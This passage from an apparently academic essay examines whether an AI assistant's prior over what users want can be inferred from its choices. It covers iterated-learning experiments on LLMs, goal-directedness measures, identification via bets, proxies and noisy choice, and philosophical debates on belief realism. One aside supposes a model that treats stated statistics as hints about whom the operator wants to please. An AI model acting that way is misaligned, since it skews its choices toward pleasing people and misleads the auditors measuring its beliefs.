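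### How a wrong decision rule produces a false prior

Researchers have inferred priors from language models by assuming a particular decision rule. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. The experimenter shows the model some data d and asks for a hypothesis h that would explain it. The experimenter then generates new data from h, shows the model only that new data in a fresh prompt, and repeats this many times.

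If the model answers by drawing a random sample from its posterior, the hypotheses end up distributed according to its prior. To see why, suppose that at some round they already follow the prior p(h). The probability that the next hypothesis is h′ is then

Σ p(h′|d) Σ p(d|h) p(h) = Σ p(h′|d) p(d) = p(h′),

where the outer sums run over the data and the inner one over the hypotheses. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there, and under mild conditions it gets there from any starting point. The calculation requires the experimenter to generate data with the same likelihoods that the model assumes. It also requires p(h′|d), the model's way of answering, to be the posterior itself. A model that reports its best guess breaks the second requirement, even if it has computed the posterior perfectly.

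In one experiment, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, how many of 10 coin tosses had come up heads, and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 tosses. They took the predicted share of heads as the coin's bias, simulated 10 tosses of a coin with that bias, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each. The estimates drifted toward a U-shaped distribution with most of its weight near 0 or 1, much as in earlier experiments with people. If this distribution is GPT-4's prior, the model assigns most of its probability to coins that land nearly always heads or nearly always tails.

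*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a model with no such belief would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model outputs the maximum likelihood estimate. If ω of the last N tosses were heads, that estimate is ω/N, and the next N tosses come from a coin with that bias. The number of heads varies at random from one set of tosses to the next, but every chain eventually reaches 0 or N and stays there. At 0, for example, the model predicts no heads, so the simulated coin never lands heads again.

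The expected number of heads doesn't change between rounds, because N tosses of a coin with bias ω/N produce ω heads on average. The share of chains that end at all heads must therefore equal the share of heads at the start. If the chains start with 5 heads in 10, half end at all heads and half at all tails. If they start with 3, 30% end at all heads and 70% at all tails. Geneticists use the same mathematics to describe how a gene's frequency drifts in a small population until the gene is universal or extinct. With 10 tosses per round, more than half of the chains would be stuck within 12 rounds.

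The maximum likelihood estimate is also what a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's bias would report if asked for the single most probable value. We can therefore hold the prior fixed, as uniform, and vary only how the model answers:

| What the model reports | Where the chains end | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw from its posterior | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.29 |
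| The average of its posterior | A hump around 0.5 | 0.22 |
| The most probable value | Half at 0, half at 1 (from an even start) | 0.5 |

Only the first row recovers the prior. The second makes the prior look concentrated on fairly balanced coins, and the third makes it look concentrated on completely unbalanced ones.

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their method requires a model to act as an approximate Bayesian agent whose answers follow its posterior. For judgments about cause and effect, they also checked whether the inferred prior predicted further answers from GPT-4. For possible causes that promote the effect, the inferred prior gave a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a uniform prior. For possible causes that prevent the effect, its error was slightly higher than the uniform prior's, 0.27 against 0.26, although its predictions correlated better with the answers. They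 skipped this check for the coins, which produced their most surprising prior, because a prior has little influence on an estimate from 10 tosses.

### Varying the starting point

If a chain samples from a posterior, its final distribution doesn't depend on where it started, but a maximum likelihood chain's does. Cui and Yu therefore propose starting chains from different numbers of heads and checking whether they end in the same distribution. They tried every starting number from 0 to 10 on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all at a sampling temperature of 1, where a model draws each token from its own output probabilities. But if nearly all the probability is on one number, the model will still give the same answer almost every time.

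GPT-4o mini's chains ended in different places depending on where they started, and the share at all heads matched the maximum likelihood prediction. The chains for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended in the same distribution for a given model from every start, and none of the three models showed the U shape. The distribution had a hump around 0.5 for the two Claude models and leaned toward tails for Llama.

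GPT-4o's chains ended near all heads wherever they started. Cui and Yu found that the model avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could get stuck only at all heads. The small model Gemma 2 2B instead avoided predicting all heads. GPT-4o's endpoint therefore results from avoiding one prediction, amplified by repetition, and is not evidence of a prior that coins land heads every time.

In a second task, the models had to predict a man's lifespan from his current age. A maximum likelihood estimator would predict that he is about to die, because a lifespan equal to his current age makes that age most probable. No model did this, and each one reached similar distributions from different starting points. A model can apparently follow different decision rules on different questions, so success on one task does not justify the assumption on another. GPT-4, the model in the original experiment,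 was not among the six, so it is still unclear whether maximum likelihood explains its U shape.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an experimenter applies the method to the papers example. The experimenter tells the assistant whether a user grumbled, asks what the user wants, and then simulates the reaction of a user with that goal. An assistant with a prior of 0.7 that samples from its posterior will name θ1 in 70 percent of rounds. If it instead always names the more probable goal, which is θ1 after a grumble and θ2 after silence, the chain moves from θ1 to θ2 with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.3, so it spends 75 percent of its time at θ1. Any assistant that answers this way and has a prior between 0.25 and 0.875 would give the same 75 percent from any starting point, because the figure comes from the experimenter's likelihoods.

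Changing the likelihoods would reveal the error. If users who want the papers gone grumbled with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, and the assistant knew this, the sampler would still produce 70 percent, but the assistant that names the likelier goal would fall to 60 percent.

The six models all date from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the coin test on newer ones. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) uses language models as the sampling step in a similar chain, and warns against trusting priors elicited this way without validation, particularly in medicine. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the same reasoning to retraining. After ten generations, all five runs had converged on similar language, with regular word forms and less varied constructions, and the paper suggests that this language reflects the model's implicit "prior" over natural language.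 Convergence alone cannot support that interpretation, because GPT-4o's coin estimates converged too.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) avoids the chain by taking the probabilities for the next toss directly from open models and comparing them with Bayesian predictions, so it doesn't matter whether an answer is a sample or a best guess. The paper tests only whether the models predict in a Bayesian way, and doesn't claim that they are explicitly Bayesian. An assistant must also turn predictions into actions, and that step again depends on the decision rule.

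### What measures of goal-directedness add

Before asking which prior and utilities a network has, an observer might ask whether it is useful to describe the network in terms of goals. Several researchers have tried to measure this, starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behavior. The system may be a device, which responds to its inputs according to a fixed table, possibly with some randomness, or an agent, which pursues a goal. The observer gives each kind a prior probability of one half, works out how well each predicts the observed behavior, and applies Bayes' rule. The indifferent planner with zero reward is in effect a device, so this method compares one of the contrived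 pairs directly with explanations that involve goals.

Their test was a small grid world in which a triangle moved among four colored balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation was much more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times as probable. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because reaching such a distant balloon by accident was even less likely than an agent taking such an inefficient route.

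In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. An agent model that allowed changes of goal explained this far better than the device model did, but an agent model with a single fixed goal explained it far worse. Whether the observer judged the triangle to be an agent or a device therefore depended on what the observer assumed about how agents choose. The observer also had to supply the list of four goals, the device model, and a rule for mistakes, under which an agent takes a best action except some fraction of the time.

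*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. It models an agent that takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of a). The agent chooses at random when β is 0 and approaches a perfect maximizer as β grows. The score is the average log probability of the observed actions under the β that predicts them best, minus their average log probability under random guessing.

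MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes to it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β may be negative. They mention that such cases could get a minus sign. But this means deciding that the mouse is pursuing what it gets rather than failing to get what it wants, which is the assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong said cannot be derived from behavior.

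The score is even less informative about the prior. The three earlier versions of the papers assistant have priors of 0.7, 0.95 and 0.1 and different payoffs under θ2. If the assistant always takes the best action, it gets the maximum score under all three. If it sometimes erred, its scores could differ between versions, but only because the measure assumes that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake.

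The observer also has to choose what the utilities may depend on. If they can depend on the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the top score, because some utility function rewards the system for doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model using utilities over the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. They add that if a system takes instructions, the utilities must be able to depend on the instruction for the measure to capture all of the system's goal-directedness. For an assistant, this again allows goals that change with the user's words, which we cannot distinguish from uncertainty about a fixed goal, whatever choices we observe.

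Easy tasks provide little evidence. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small navigation task, the policies remained optimal, but the score for the task's own reward fell because more policies would have done well. An assistant that satisfies most users with almost any reply would also score low, even if it aimed just as strongly to satisfy them.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a ratio that is easier to estimate. It compares how likely a policy is to arise from near-optimal pursuit of a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to arise from a random choice of policy. Another version compares rewards concentrated on a few states with rewards spread over many. They tested an analogue of this second version on the language model Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning copies with a training signal from one random token per text,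 ten random tokens, or all tokens. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations on one set of mathematics problems could also tell the copies apart on a different set. This shows that the kind of training leaves a detectable trace, but it does not show that a copy has goals, let alone beliefs about a user's goals.

These measures are more useful to our observer as a check on whether a prior is worth attributing. Orseau and colleagues discuss Dennett's example of a thermostat, which is a borderline case because the rule "start heating when it is too cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The papers example is close to borderline too, because the user has only two possible reactions. "Discard after a grumble, otherwise leave" is shorter than a description with a prior, two likelihoods and six payoffs. A description with a prior becomes the shorter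 one only when it covers many interruption costs and kinds of remark, because a table of responses would need a separate entry for each.

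## What extra assumptions or data would identify the prior?

To infer one thing from behavior, an observer has to hold something else fixed. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides the description of an agent into a normative part, which the observer sets by assumption, and a descriptive part, which the observer infers. To infer a prior, the observer needs either an assumption that fixes how large the utilities are under one objective compared with another, or data that would reveal it. Several assumptions would work, but some are much more plausible than others when the unknown is what a person wants.

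### Known payoffs and switching points

If the observer knows every payoff in the papers example, including how payoffs compare across the two columns, one switching point is enough to identify the prior. The switch from asking to discarding at an interruption cost of 1.8 gave a prior of 0.7.

The observer can also keep the payoffs fixed and change the mix of users. Suppose the observer truthfully tells the assistant that, with probability α, an actor who wants the papers kept has taken the user's place. The probability of θ1 then falls from p to (1 − α)p. With the usual penalty of 1 for interrupting, leaving the papers becomes better than asking when this probability drops below 1/4. If the assistant switches from asking to leaving the papers at α = 9/14, its prior p is (1/4)/(5/14), which is again 0.7.

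*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a medical version. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable decides which one works. The experimenter sets that variable to 1 with probability α and looks for the α at which the agent changes treatment. At that α, the two treatments have equal expected utility, and the resulting equation gives partial information about how effective the agent believes they are.

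Levine then explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt that turns this trick into a general method. The agent makes a decision and receives a known utility, and the decision does not alter the variables that the utility depends on. An experimenter can make "local interventions", which replace a variable's value with a chosen function of it or hide some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which intervention has been made. Its regret is how far its policy's utility falls below the best achievable in the altered environment.

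If the regret is at most δ under every local intervention, then for almost all environments of this kind, the policy determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If δ is 0, the policy determines the causal graph and the joint probability distribution exactly. The proof works by mixing pairs of interventions, finding where the best action changes, and solving for one probability at a time.

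The user's goal affects the utility, so if the model includes that goal as a variable, the joint distribution contains both the prior and the likelihoods. If the assistant is permitted some regret, its behavior identifies the prior only to within a range. With a permitted regret of 0.1, for example, it might switch from asking to leaving at any probability between 0.225 and 0.275, so a switch at α = 9/14 would show only that its prior is between 0.63 and 0.77.

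The low-regret premise is demanding because regret compares the policy with the best one for the actual environment. An assistant that keeps regret low everywhere must therefore act on a prior close to the true share of users who want their papers gone, which a researcher could estimate by surveying users. If the assistant's prior is wrong, the theorem does not apply, but a switching point still reveals that prior as long as the assistant maximizes expected utility under it. The extraction method also needs unlimited access to the policy's exact action probabilities. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem how many sampled actions would be enough instead. The set-up also assumes that decisions do not affect the environment, which excludes conversations in which a question changes what the user says next.

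In a follow-up that Levine also describes, Richens, Everitt and Abel consider agents that can pursue many different multi-step goals. They show that how the environment responds to such an agent's actions can be estimated from its policy. For goals that chain n steps together, the error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails. The tester assigns the goals, so the assumption that utilities are known is easier to accept. But the method recovers probabilities of what happens next, so applying it to an assistant might reveal how the assistant expects users to reply rather than what it expects them to want.

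The assumption that we know the payoffs is most plausible when developers wrote them down, as they did for the Minecraft assistants. For a chatbot, nobody has written down how bad it is to disappoint one kind of user compared with another. Levine warns that even when the payoffs are written down, an agent trained by reinforcement learning often has a utility function that differs from its reward, especially when deployed in conditions unlike those of its training.

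### A reward worth the same under every goal

Suppose the observer knows only that an interruption is equally harmful whatever the user wants. The assistant switches from asking to discarding when the harm of an interruption reaches 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the tester removes the option of discarding without approval, the assistant switches from asking to leaving at 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Both switching points are products of a probability and a stake, so the observer can't work out the factors from them. An assistant with a prior of 0.35, a gain of 8 from rightly discarding the papers and a loss of about 2.77 from wrongly discarding them would switch at the same two points.

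A bet whose outcome depends on the objective reveals the probability. Suppose the assistant must choose between a guaranteed number of interruptions and ten interruptions that happen only if the user wants the papers gone. If the assistant gives that objective a probability of 0.7, the second option averages 10 × 0.7 = 7 interruptions, so the assistant is indifferent when the first option is seven interruptions. The stakes of 4 and 6 do not affect this result. With more than two objectives, the observer needs one such bet for each objective except the last, whose probability is one minus the sum of the others.

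All of this assumes that an interruption is equally bad under both objectives. The version of the assistant with a prior of 0.95 treats an interruption as 8.14 times as bad under θ2 as under the other objective, but it is also indifferent at seven, so the observer cannot tell from its choices that they picked the wrong unit.

A bet also needs someone to settle it, and what a user wanted is usually known only from what the user says or does. The assistant is then betting on the user's answer, which its own actions can influence. Suppose people who have lost their papers tend to say they never needed them. An assistant that discards the papers first would have good reason to bet on θ1 whatever its prior. A tester can reduce this problem by asking the user a neutral question beforehand and keeping the answer hidden from the assistant until it has placed its bet. This works for the papers, but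 less well for a goal the user has not yet formed, because there may be no fact to bet on.

Tsakas replaces the assumption of equal value with one that is easier to defend. The observer has the agent bet on a "proxy", which is correlated with the state but doesn't matter to the agent once she knows the state. For the woman whose husband is paralyzed, the proxy is the treatment he receives in a clinical trial, either a drug or a placebo with equal chances. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he received. Bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't, therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he received the drug in each case.

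Suppose she gives a probability of 0.8 that he received the drug if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not. These average to the known 0.5 probability that he received the drug only if his probability of recovery is 0.25. The joint probability of placebo and recovery is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of placebo gives a probability of 0.1 that he recovers on the placebo, which is what she would have believed without the trial. Her insurance decision had implied 0.9. If 0.1 is right, a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well as when he is not.

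The method assumes that the agent has no stake in the proxy once the state is known, that some event involving the proxy gives no information about the state (as with the placebo here), and that the agent accepts the proxy's objective probabilities. Under these assumptions, Tsakas proves that the agent's belief can be identified if and only if the proxy's distributions under the different states are linearly independent. With two states, this means only that the distributions differ. The agent's choices can sometimes refute the three assumptions but can never confirm them.

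In the papers example, the proxy could be whether the user grumbles. Suppose the assistant gives a grumble probability 0.9 under the first objective and 0.3 under the second, and its prior on the first is p. If its overall probability of a grumble matches the true rate of 72 percent, then 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.72, so p = 0.7 whatever the payoffs. But if its overall probability is 60 percent, p is 0.5, and an observer who used the true rate has overestimated it by 0.2. The proxy also needs at least as many possible outcomes as there are objectives. Settling bets that count only under a given objective still requires someone to establish what the user wanted.

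### Supplying the probability from outside

Remarks from the user only multiply the assistant's odds on θ1, but a probability supplied from outside replaces them. Suppose a tester tells the assistant that exactly half of the users in this office want such papers gone. Three versions that have so far behaved identically now do different things:

| Original prior on θ1 | Choice when told that half want the papers gone | Stated probability at which discarding and leaving are equally good |
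|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Ask | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | Leave | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | Discard | 0.07 |

The relative stakes can be calculated from the last column. If the assistant is indifferent when the probability of θ1 is 0.6, then 0.6 times the gain from rightly discarding equals 0.4 times the loss from wrongly discarding, so the loss is 3/2 times the gain. Its ordinary choices showed that the prior odds on θ1, multiplied by the ratio of gain to loss, equal 14/9. The prior odds are therefore 14/9 × 3/2 = 7/3, which gives θ1 a prior of 0.7.

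Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyze the first half of this calculation. Their observer knows the probability that acting is correct in each case and wants to infer how the decision-maker trades off the two kinds of mistake. The best rule is to act when the probability is above a threshold set by this trade-off. For discarding against leaving, the threshold is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. To estimate the threshold to within ε, the observer needs a number of decisions proportional to 1/(dε), where d measures how common cases near the threshold are. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough. Nobody would quarantine a traveler with a perfectly accurate negative test, so the observer can't learn from that decision how a government weighs freedom against public health. Laidlaw and Russell also show that the observer can recover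 the trade-off from someone who ignores part of the evidence, if the observer knows which decision rules that person considers. Under a further smoothness condition, the observer doesn't need to know those rules.

In a theorem by Karni and Schmeidler, which Baccelli discusses, the agent ranks lotteries over states and outcomes together, with entries such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery specifies the probability of every state, so the ranking doesn't depend on the agent's own beliefs and shows how its utilities compare across states. If the agent's preferences within each state match those in its ordinary choices, the observer can divide the weights inferred from its ordinary choices by these utilities to recover its probabilities. The observer can also use the rankings to distinguish a Mr. Smith who thinks his wife cannot die from one to whom nothing would matter if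 she did.

Baccelli objects that some of these rankings don't correspond to any choice. Ranking a lottery in which the operation will probably succeed above one in which it will probably fail means choosing between two sets of beliefs, but an agent acts only on the beliefs it has. Baccelli concludes that a complete solution must rely on preferences that go beyond choices.

The calculation for the papers avoids the most serious part of this objection because it only compares actions under a single stated probability. Baccelli interprets such comparisons as choices the agent would make if it had different beliefs. Tsakas mentions several theories that use these comparisons, as well as a proposal by Schervish and colleagues to have the agent compare lotteries in different states.

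These comparisons are mostly hypothetical for a person, but a tester can put the stated probability in the prompt of a fresh copy of a network and observe what it does. This makes stated probabilities one of the more practical ways to identify the prior, provided the copy adopts them. If the copy instead averages the stated probability with its own prior of 0.7, it will be indifferent between discarding and leaving the papers at a stated probability of 0.5, and the observer will infer a prior of about 0.61. A tester could detect the averaging by stating that no user here wants such papers gone. A copy that adopted this probability of zero would leave the papers alone, while one that averages would still give θ1 a probability of 0.35 and would ask.

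The copy's utilities must also stay the same whatever figure is in the prompt, and no test of its choices can confirm that they do. This assumption seems fair when the figure is a plain statistic about other people, but it is weaker if the model has learned to treat such remarks as hints about whom the operator wants to please.

### Influence over what is true

Jacques Drèze's approach requires an agent that can affect which state occurs. For example, an archer who will receive $100 for missing a target has a reason to miss it. This complicates the inference from bets to beliefs, but the state an agent tries to bring about also shows how it compares outcomes in different states, which ordinary bets don't show.

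In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) studies a simple version in which the observer sees the bets but not the actions that influence the state. For each bet, the agent brings about whichever available probability distribution over states gives the highest expected utility. For example, a manager might decide whether an employee gets promoted. If a bet pays her $100 for no promotion, she doesn't care whether it pays $50 or nothing for a promotion, because she will make sure the employee isn't promoted. An observer unaware of her authority might think she considers the promotion impossible.

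Baccelli concludes that, in general, influence is not enough to identify beliefs when utility may depend on the state. One difficulty arises even in the simple model, where the manager bets the same way as an optimist who has no influence but has a set of priors and judges each bet by the prior most favorable to it. An observer would need to know what the manager can influence before treating her bets as evidence about her beliefs.

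To use this method on an assistant, a tester would have to let it change what its users want, which is a bad thing to allow for a measurement. A gentler version would let the assistant choose which of two people to help, when one is more likely to want the papers gone. Its choice would affect which objective it serves without changing what anyone wants. But the choice would also depend on how much weight it gives to the other person going without help.

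### How often evidence arrives and what it is worth

Economists have also tried to infer agents' beliefs from how they respond to information. In Jay Lu's "Bayesian Identification" (2019), as Tsakas describes it, the analyst gives the agent information and observes how often it makes each choice under different information structures. Tsakas considers the method very promising, though it may need a large dataset.

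Frequencies help because a Bayesian's posteriors must average to the prior. In the papers example, 72 percent of users grumble if 70 percent want the papers gone. The assistant with a prior of 0.7 has a posterior of 0.875 after a grumble and 0.25 after silence, and 0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.7. At the same frequencies, the version with a prior of 0.95 has posteriors of about 0.98 and 0.73, which average 0.91, and the posteriors of the version with a prior of 0.1 average 0.18. Only the first version's beliefs fit the rate at which users actually grumble.

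The calculation requires an assistant that updates by Bayes' rule, has the same utilities whatever evidence arrives, and expects each kind of evidence as often as it occurs. The last condition comes close to assuming the answer, because if the assistant is right about how often users grumble and how users with each goal behave, its prior must equal the actual share of users who want the papers gone. That may be roughly true of a network whose training included many such users. It is much harder to assume when the network moves to a new group of people, because it may still expect the frequencies of its old users.

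How much an agent would give up for information does not identify its prior at all. In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, Whitmeyer (2024) considers an observer who sees how an agent ranks experiments, which are sources of evidence with known likelihoods. The agent is Bayesian and maximizes expected utility, there are finitely many states, and utilities are bounded. Only finitely many of the agent's actions are ever uniquely best, and no two of those have the same payoffs in every state.

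If the observer knows the prior, and the prior rules out no state, they can work out from a finite list of rankings which beliefs make each action best. Adding a few measured differences in utility between experiments fixes the utilities, up to an amount that may depend on the state but not on the action. The observer could then tell how the stakes compare. But Whitmeyer also shows that, when the observer doesn't know the prior, the same data fit every prior that rules out no state, each combined with a different decision problem. In the papers example, overhearing the user's reaction before acting raises the expected utility from 1.8 to 1.98. To hear it, the assistant with a prior of 0.7 would accept an interruption that lowers utility by up to 0.18, and so would the other two versions.

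### Noise in people's choices

The remaining approach is to infer the scale of the utilities from people's mistakes. Suppose people follow the softmax, or Boltzmann-rational, choice rule that MacDermott and colleagues used to model agents. A person with objective θ then chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(β U(a,θ)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Multiplying the utilities under one objective by a constant now changes the likelihoods, so the observer can no longer choose their scale arbitrarily.

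Suppose the assistant asks what to do with the papers and follows the answer. A user with θ1 gains 4 by giving the right answer instead of the wrong one, and a user with θ2 avoids a loss of 6. If β is 0.5, the odds of a right answer are e² to 1 for the θ1 user and e³ to 1 for the θ2 user, so they answer wrongly about 11.9 and 4.7 percent of the time, respectively.

An observer can infer from the assistant's choices after each answer, at various interruption costs, that "bin them" multiplies the odds on θ1 by about 18.6 and "keep them" divides them by about 8. These two factors determine both slip rates because there are only two possible answers, whose probabilities must add up to 1 under each objective. The log odds of a correct answer are then 2 and 3. Dividing these by β gives stakes of 4 and 6, from which the observer can calculate the prior, 0.7. If there are more possible remarks than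 objectives, the factors by which remarks change the odds are no longer enough to determine the likelihoods.

The observer has to know β to recover the actual size of the stakes. The ratio of 2 to 3 is enough to recover the prior, so β only needs to be the same under both objectives, or to differ by a known factor. If it can differ by an unknown factor, the scale is undetermined again. For example, the version with a prior of 0.95 has a stake of 48.86 under θ2. If users who want the papers kept have a β of about 0.061, the product of β and the stake is still 3, so they slip just as often as before and the assistant makes the same choices. If their β were also 0.5, they would slip about once in 40 billion answers, and the assistant would treat their words very differently.

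The identification therefore rests on the assumption that people with different goals are equally careful when the stakes are the same. A hastily typed request may come from someone who doesn't much mind the result, or from someone who cares a great deal but is in a hurry. We can learn only the product of care and stakes from their error rates. This assumption about psychology is again a comparison between different people's utilities.

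The method also assumes that the assistant weighs its users' stakes exactly as they do. An assistance game guarantees this, but training on human ratings does not. An assistant with a prior of about 0.82 that gave double weight to users who want their papers kept would make the same choices as the assistant with a prior of 0.7, so the observer would report 0.7 for both.

Random errors in the assistant's choices also help identify its prior. Before any hint, the assistant with a prior of 0.7 prefers asking to discarding by 0.8. After a grumble, it prefers discarding by 0.25, so the first gap is 3.2 times the second. The ratio is about 3.9 for a prior of 0.95 and 1.6 for a prior of 0.1. If the assistant chooses by softmax, the log odds between two actions are β times the gap, so versions that behave identically when they always take the best action would make mistakes at different relative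 rates. The ratios differ because updating on a grumble divides by its overall probability, which changes the size of the gap but not which action is best.

Some training methods aim at roughly this kind of policy. Jarrett and colleagues list several decision procedures, including one that maximizes utility minus a weighted penalty for departing from a reference policy. For a single choice, the best such policy gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(expected utility / penalty weight). A developer who has the reference policy and knows the penalty weight could, in principle, calculate the gaps in expected utility between actions from the trained network's probabilities.

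But small departures from the model would distort the estimated prior. Suppose the assistant's choices become slightly more random after a user grumbles, so that its β falls by 10 percent. An observer who assumes a constant β would calculate that the assistant had given grumbling a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.72, and would report a prior of 0.83 instead of 0.7.

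## Can a network have a prior that it never represents?

Suppose one of these methods works, and an observer concludes that an assistant has a prior of 0.7 on θ1, the objective of a user who wants the papers gone. The method would also give 0.7 for a lookup table with the same responses, although the table contains no probabilities. Some philosophers would say that the table has this prior, some that it has no prior, and some that the only real issue is whether the number is useful.

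### Beliefs as interpretations of behavior

Interpretivists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what it does. Frank Ramsey's plan to measure beliefs through bets belongs to this tradition, as does Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. On this view, a prior is a pattern in a network's policy, and the network can have that prior without storing anything that corresponds to it.

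People already interpret each other by attributing beliefs and desires. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this worked well long before anyone had much access to what happens inside a brain. Not every belief seems to need its own mental record either, since most people believe that their shoes are not edible, though few have ever thought about it.

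Several interpretations can fit a network's behavior equally well, as with the three versions of the papers assistant, whose priors are 0.7, 0.95 and 0.1. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis dealt with this problem using a principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the subject is right about most things. Lewis's interpreter allows the subject the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. If 70 percent of the users in training wanted their papers gone, either interpreter would favor the version with a prior of 0.7.

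Charity is an awkward rule for an auditor, however, because it tends to explain away the mistakes the auditor is looking for. If an assistant wrongly expected 95 percent of users to want their papers gone, but was unusually afraid of losing papers, a charitable interpreter would describe it as well informed and normally cautious. An interpretivist can reply that there is no hidden mistake if a well-informed, normally cautious assistant would make the same choice in every possible case. But the possible cases include ones where the assistant is told the probabilities, and there the three versions respond differently. Interpretivists who count these responses may not need charity.

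### Zynda's challenge

Even if everyone agrees on 0.7, the assistant's choices do not show that its degrees of belief are probabilities. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* criticizes decision theorists for rarely separating the justification of claims about rational belief from the measurement of someone's beliefs. The complete class theorem helps with justification, since it shows why a sensible policy has to look Bayesian, but it does not measure anything inside the system that follows the policy.

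Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, made the gap precise. Preferences that fit probabilities and expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if the decision rule changes to match. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, works through a version in which the new degree of belief in any event E is

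b(E) = 9p(E) + 1.

In the papers example, b is 7.3 for the user wanting the papers gone and 3.7 for the user wanting them kept. It is 10 for anything certain and 1 for anything impossible. Probabilities of exclusive alternatives add up, but 7.3 and 3.7 make 11, so b is not a probability even after rescaling to a maximum of 1. Now let the assistant choose the action that maximizes

Σ [b(θ)U(a,θ) − U(a,θ)], summed over every θ.

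Since b(θ) − 1 = 9p(θ), this sum is always 9 times the expected utility. Discarding the papers scores 9, asking scores 16.2 and leaving them scores 0, so the assistant asks, as it did when the scores were 1, 1.8 and 0.

We then need a reason to say that the assistant's real degree of belief is 0.7 and not 7.3. One option is to treat only the features common to all such descriptions as real. Zynda argued that this would leave little more than an ordering. It could be a fact that the assistant considers θ1 more likely than θ2, but not that it considers θ1 more than twice as likely. Zynda combined this with the view that probabilities and utilities are essentially devices for interpreting preferences.

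Ordering the objectives by probability is not enough to explain what the assistant does. Priors of 0.7 and 0.9 give the same order, but with the original payoffs the assistant asks at 0.7 and discards at 0.9.

### Which differences are only notation?

Elliott replies on behalf of realists, who think that degrees of belief are psychologically real and help to cause preferences. Constructivists treat probabilities as a way of summarizing preferences, so they have no reason to distinguish between two descriptions that give the same preferences, whereas realists have to say which differences between such descriptions matter.

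Elliott compares measuring belief to measuring length. Rods of 2 and 3 meters make 5 meters when laid end to end. We could instead record each length as 10 to the power of its meters, so that the rods measure 100 and 1,000, and multiply to get 100,000 for the pair. The rods are unchanged, and a physical law that uses lengths must take a different form on the new scale but still describes the same facts. In the same way, b and its unusual decision rule rewrite 0.7 and expected utility, and the belief itself is neither number. Elliott suggests that human degrees of belief are probably patterns of connection between neurons, which we identify by how they normally relate to evidence and behavior.

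Elliott limits this tolerance by setting conditions for two theories to have the same structure. A single formula must translate every degree of belief, and another must translate every utility. The translation must preserve preferences, and both theories must allow any admissible belief to be paired with any admissible utility.

Zynda's example passes, but another kind of rival does not. Suppose we square the probabilities, giving 0.49 and 0.09, and add an attitude to risk that takes their square roots before using them to weight the payoffs. The choices are unchanged, but on the usual reading this describes an assistant with different beliefs and a taste for risk that the original lacked.

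Offsetting a change in probability with a change in stakes also fails Elliott's test. To get from the assistant with a prior of 0.7 to the one with 0.95, we keep a payoff of −1 unchanged under θ1 but change it to −8.14 under θ2, and no single function of the payoff does both. For a realist, the two descriptions therefore attribute different psychologies, and at most one is correct.

This conclusion is less certain for goals than for Elliott's case, which starts with outcomes that are worth the same in every state. Human goals have no obvious common unit of value, so choosing a separate unit for each goal may also be only a matter of notation.

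A realist can answer that beliefs guide expectations as well as choices. The assistant with a prior of 0.7 should expect a grumble with probability 0.72, compared with 0.87 for a prior of 0.95 and 0.36 for a prior of 0.1. These expectations don't depend on the units chosen for the payoffs. If one internal state produces both the network's expectations about users and its choices on their behalf, there is good reason to identify the prior with that state.

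### Four criteria for a represented prior

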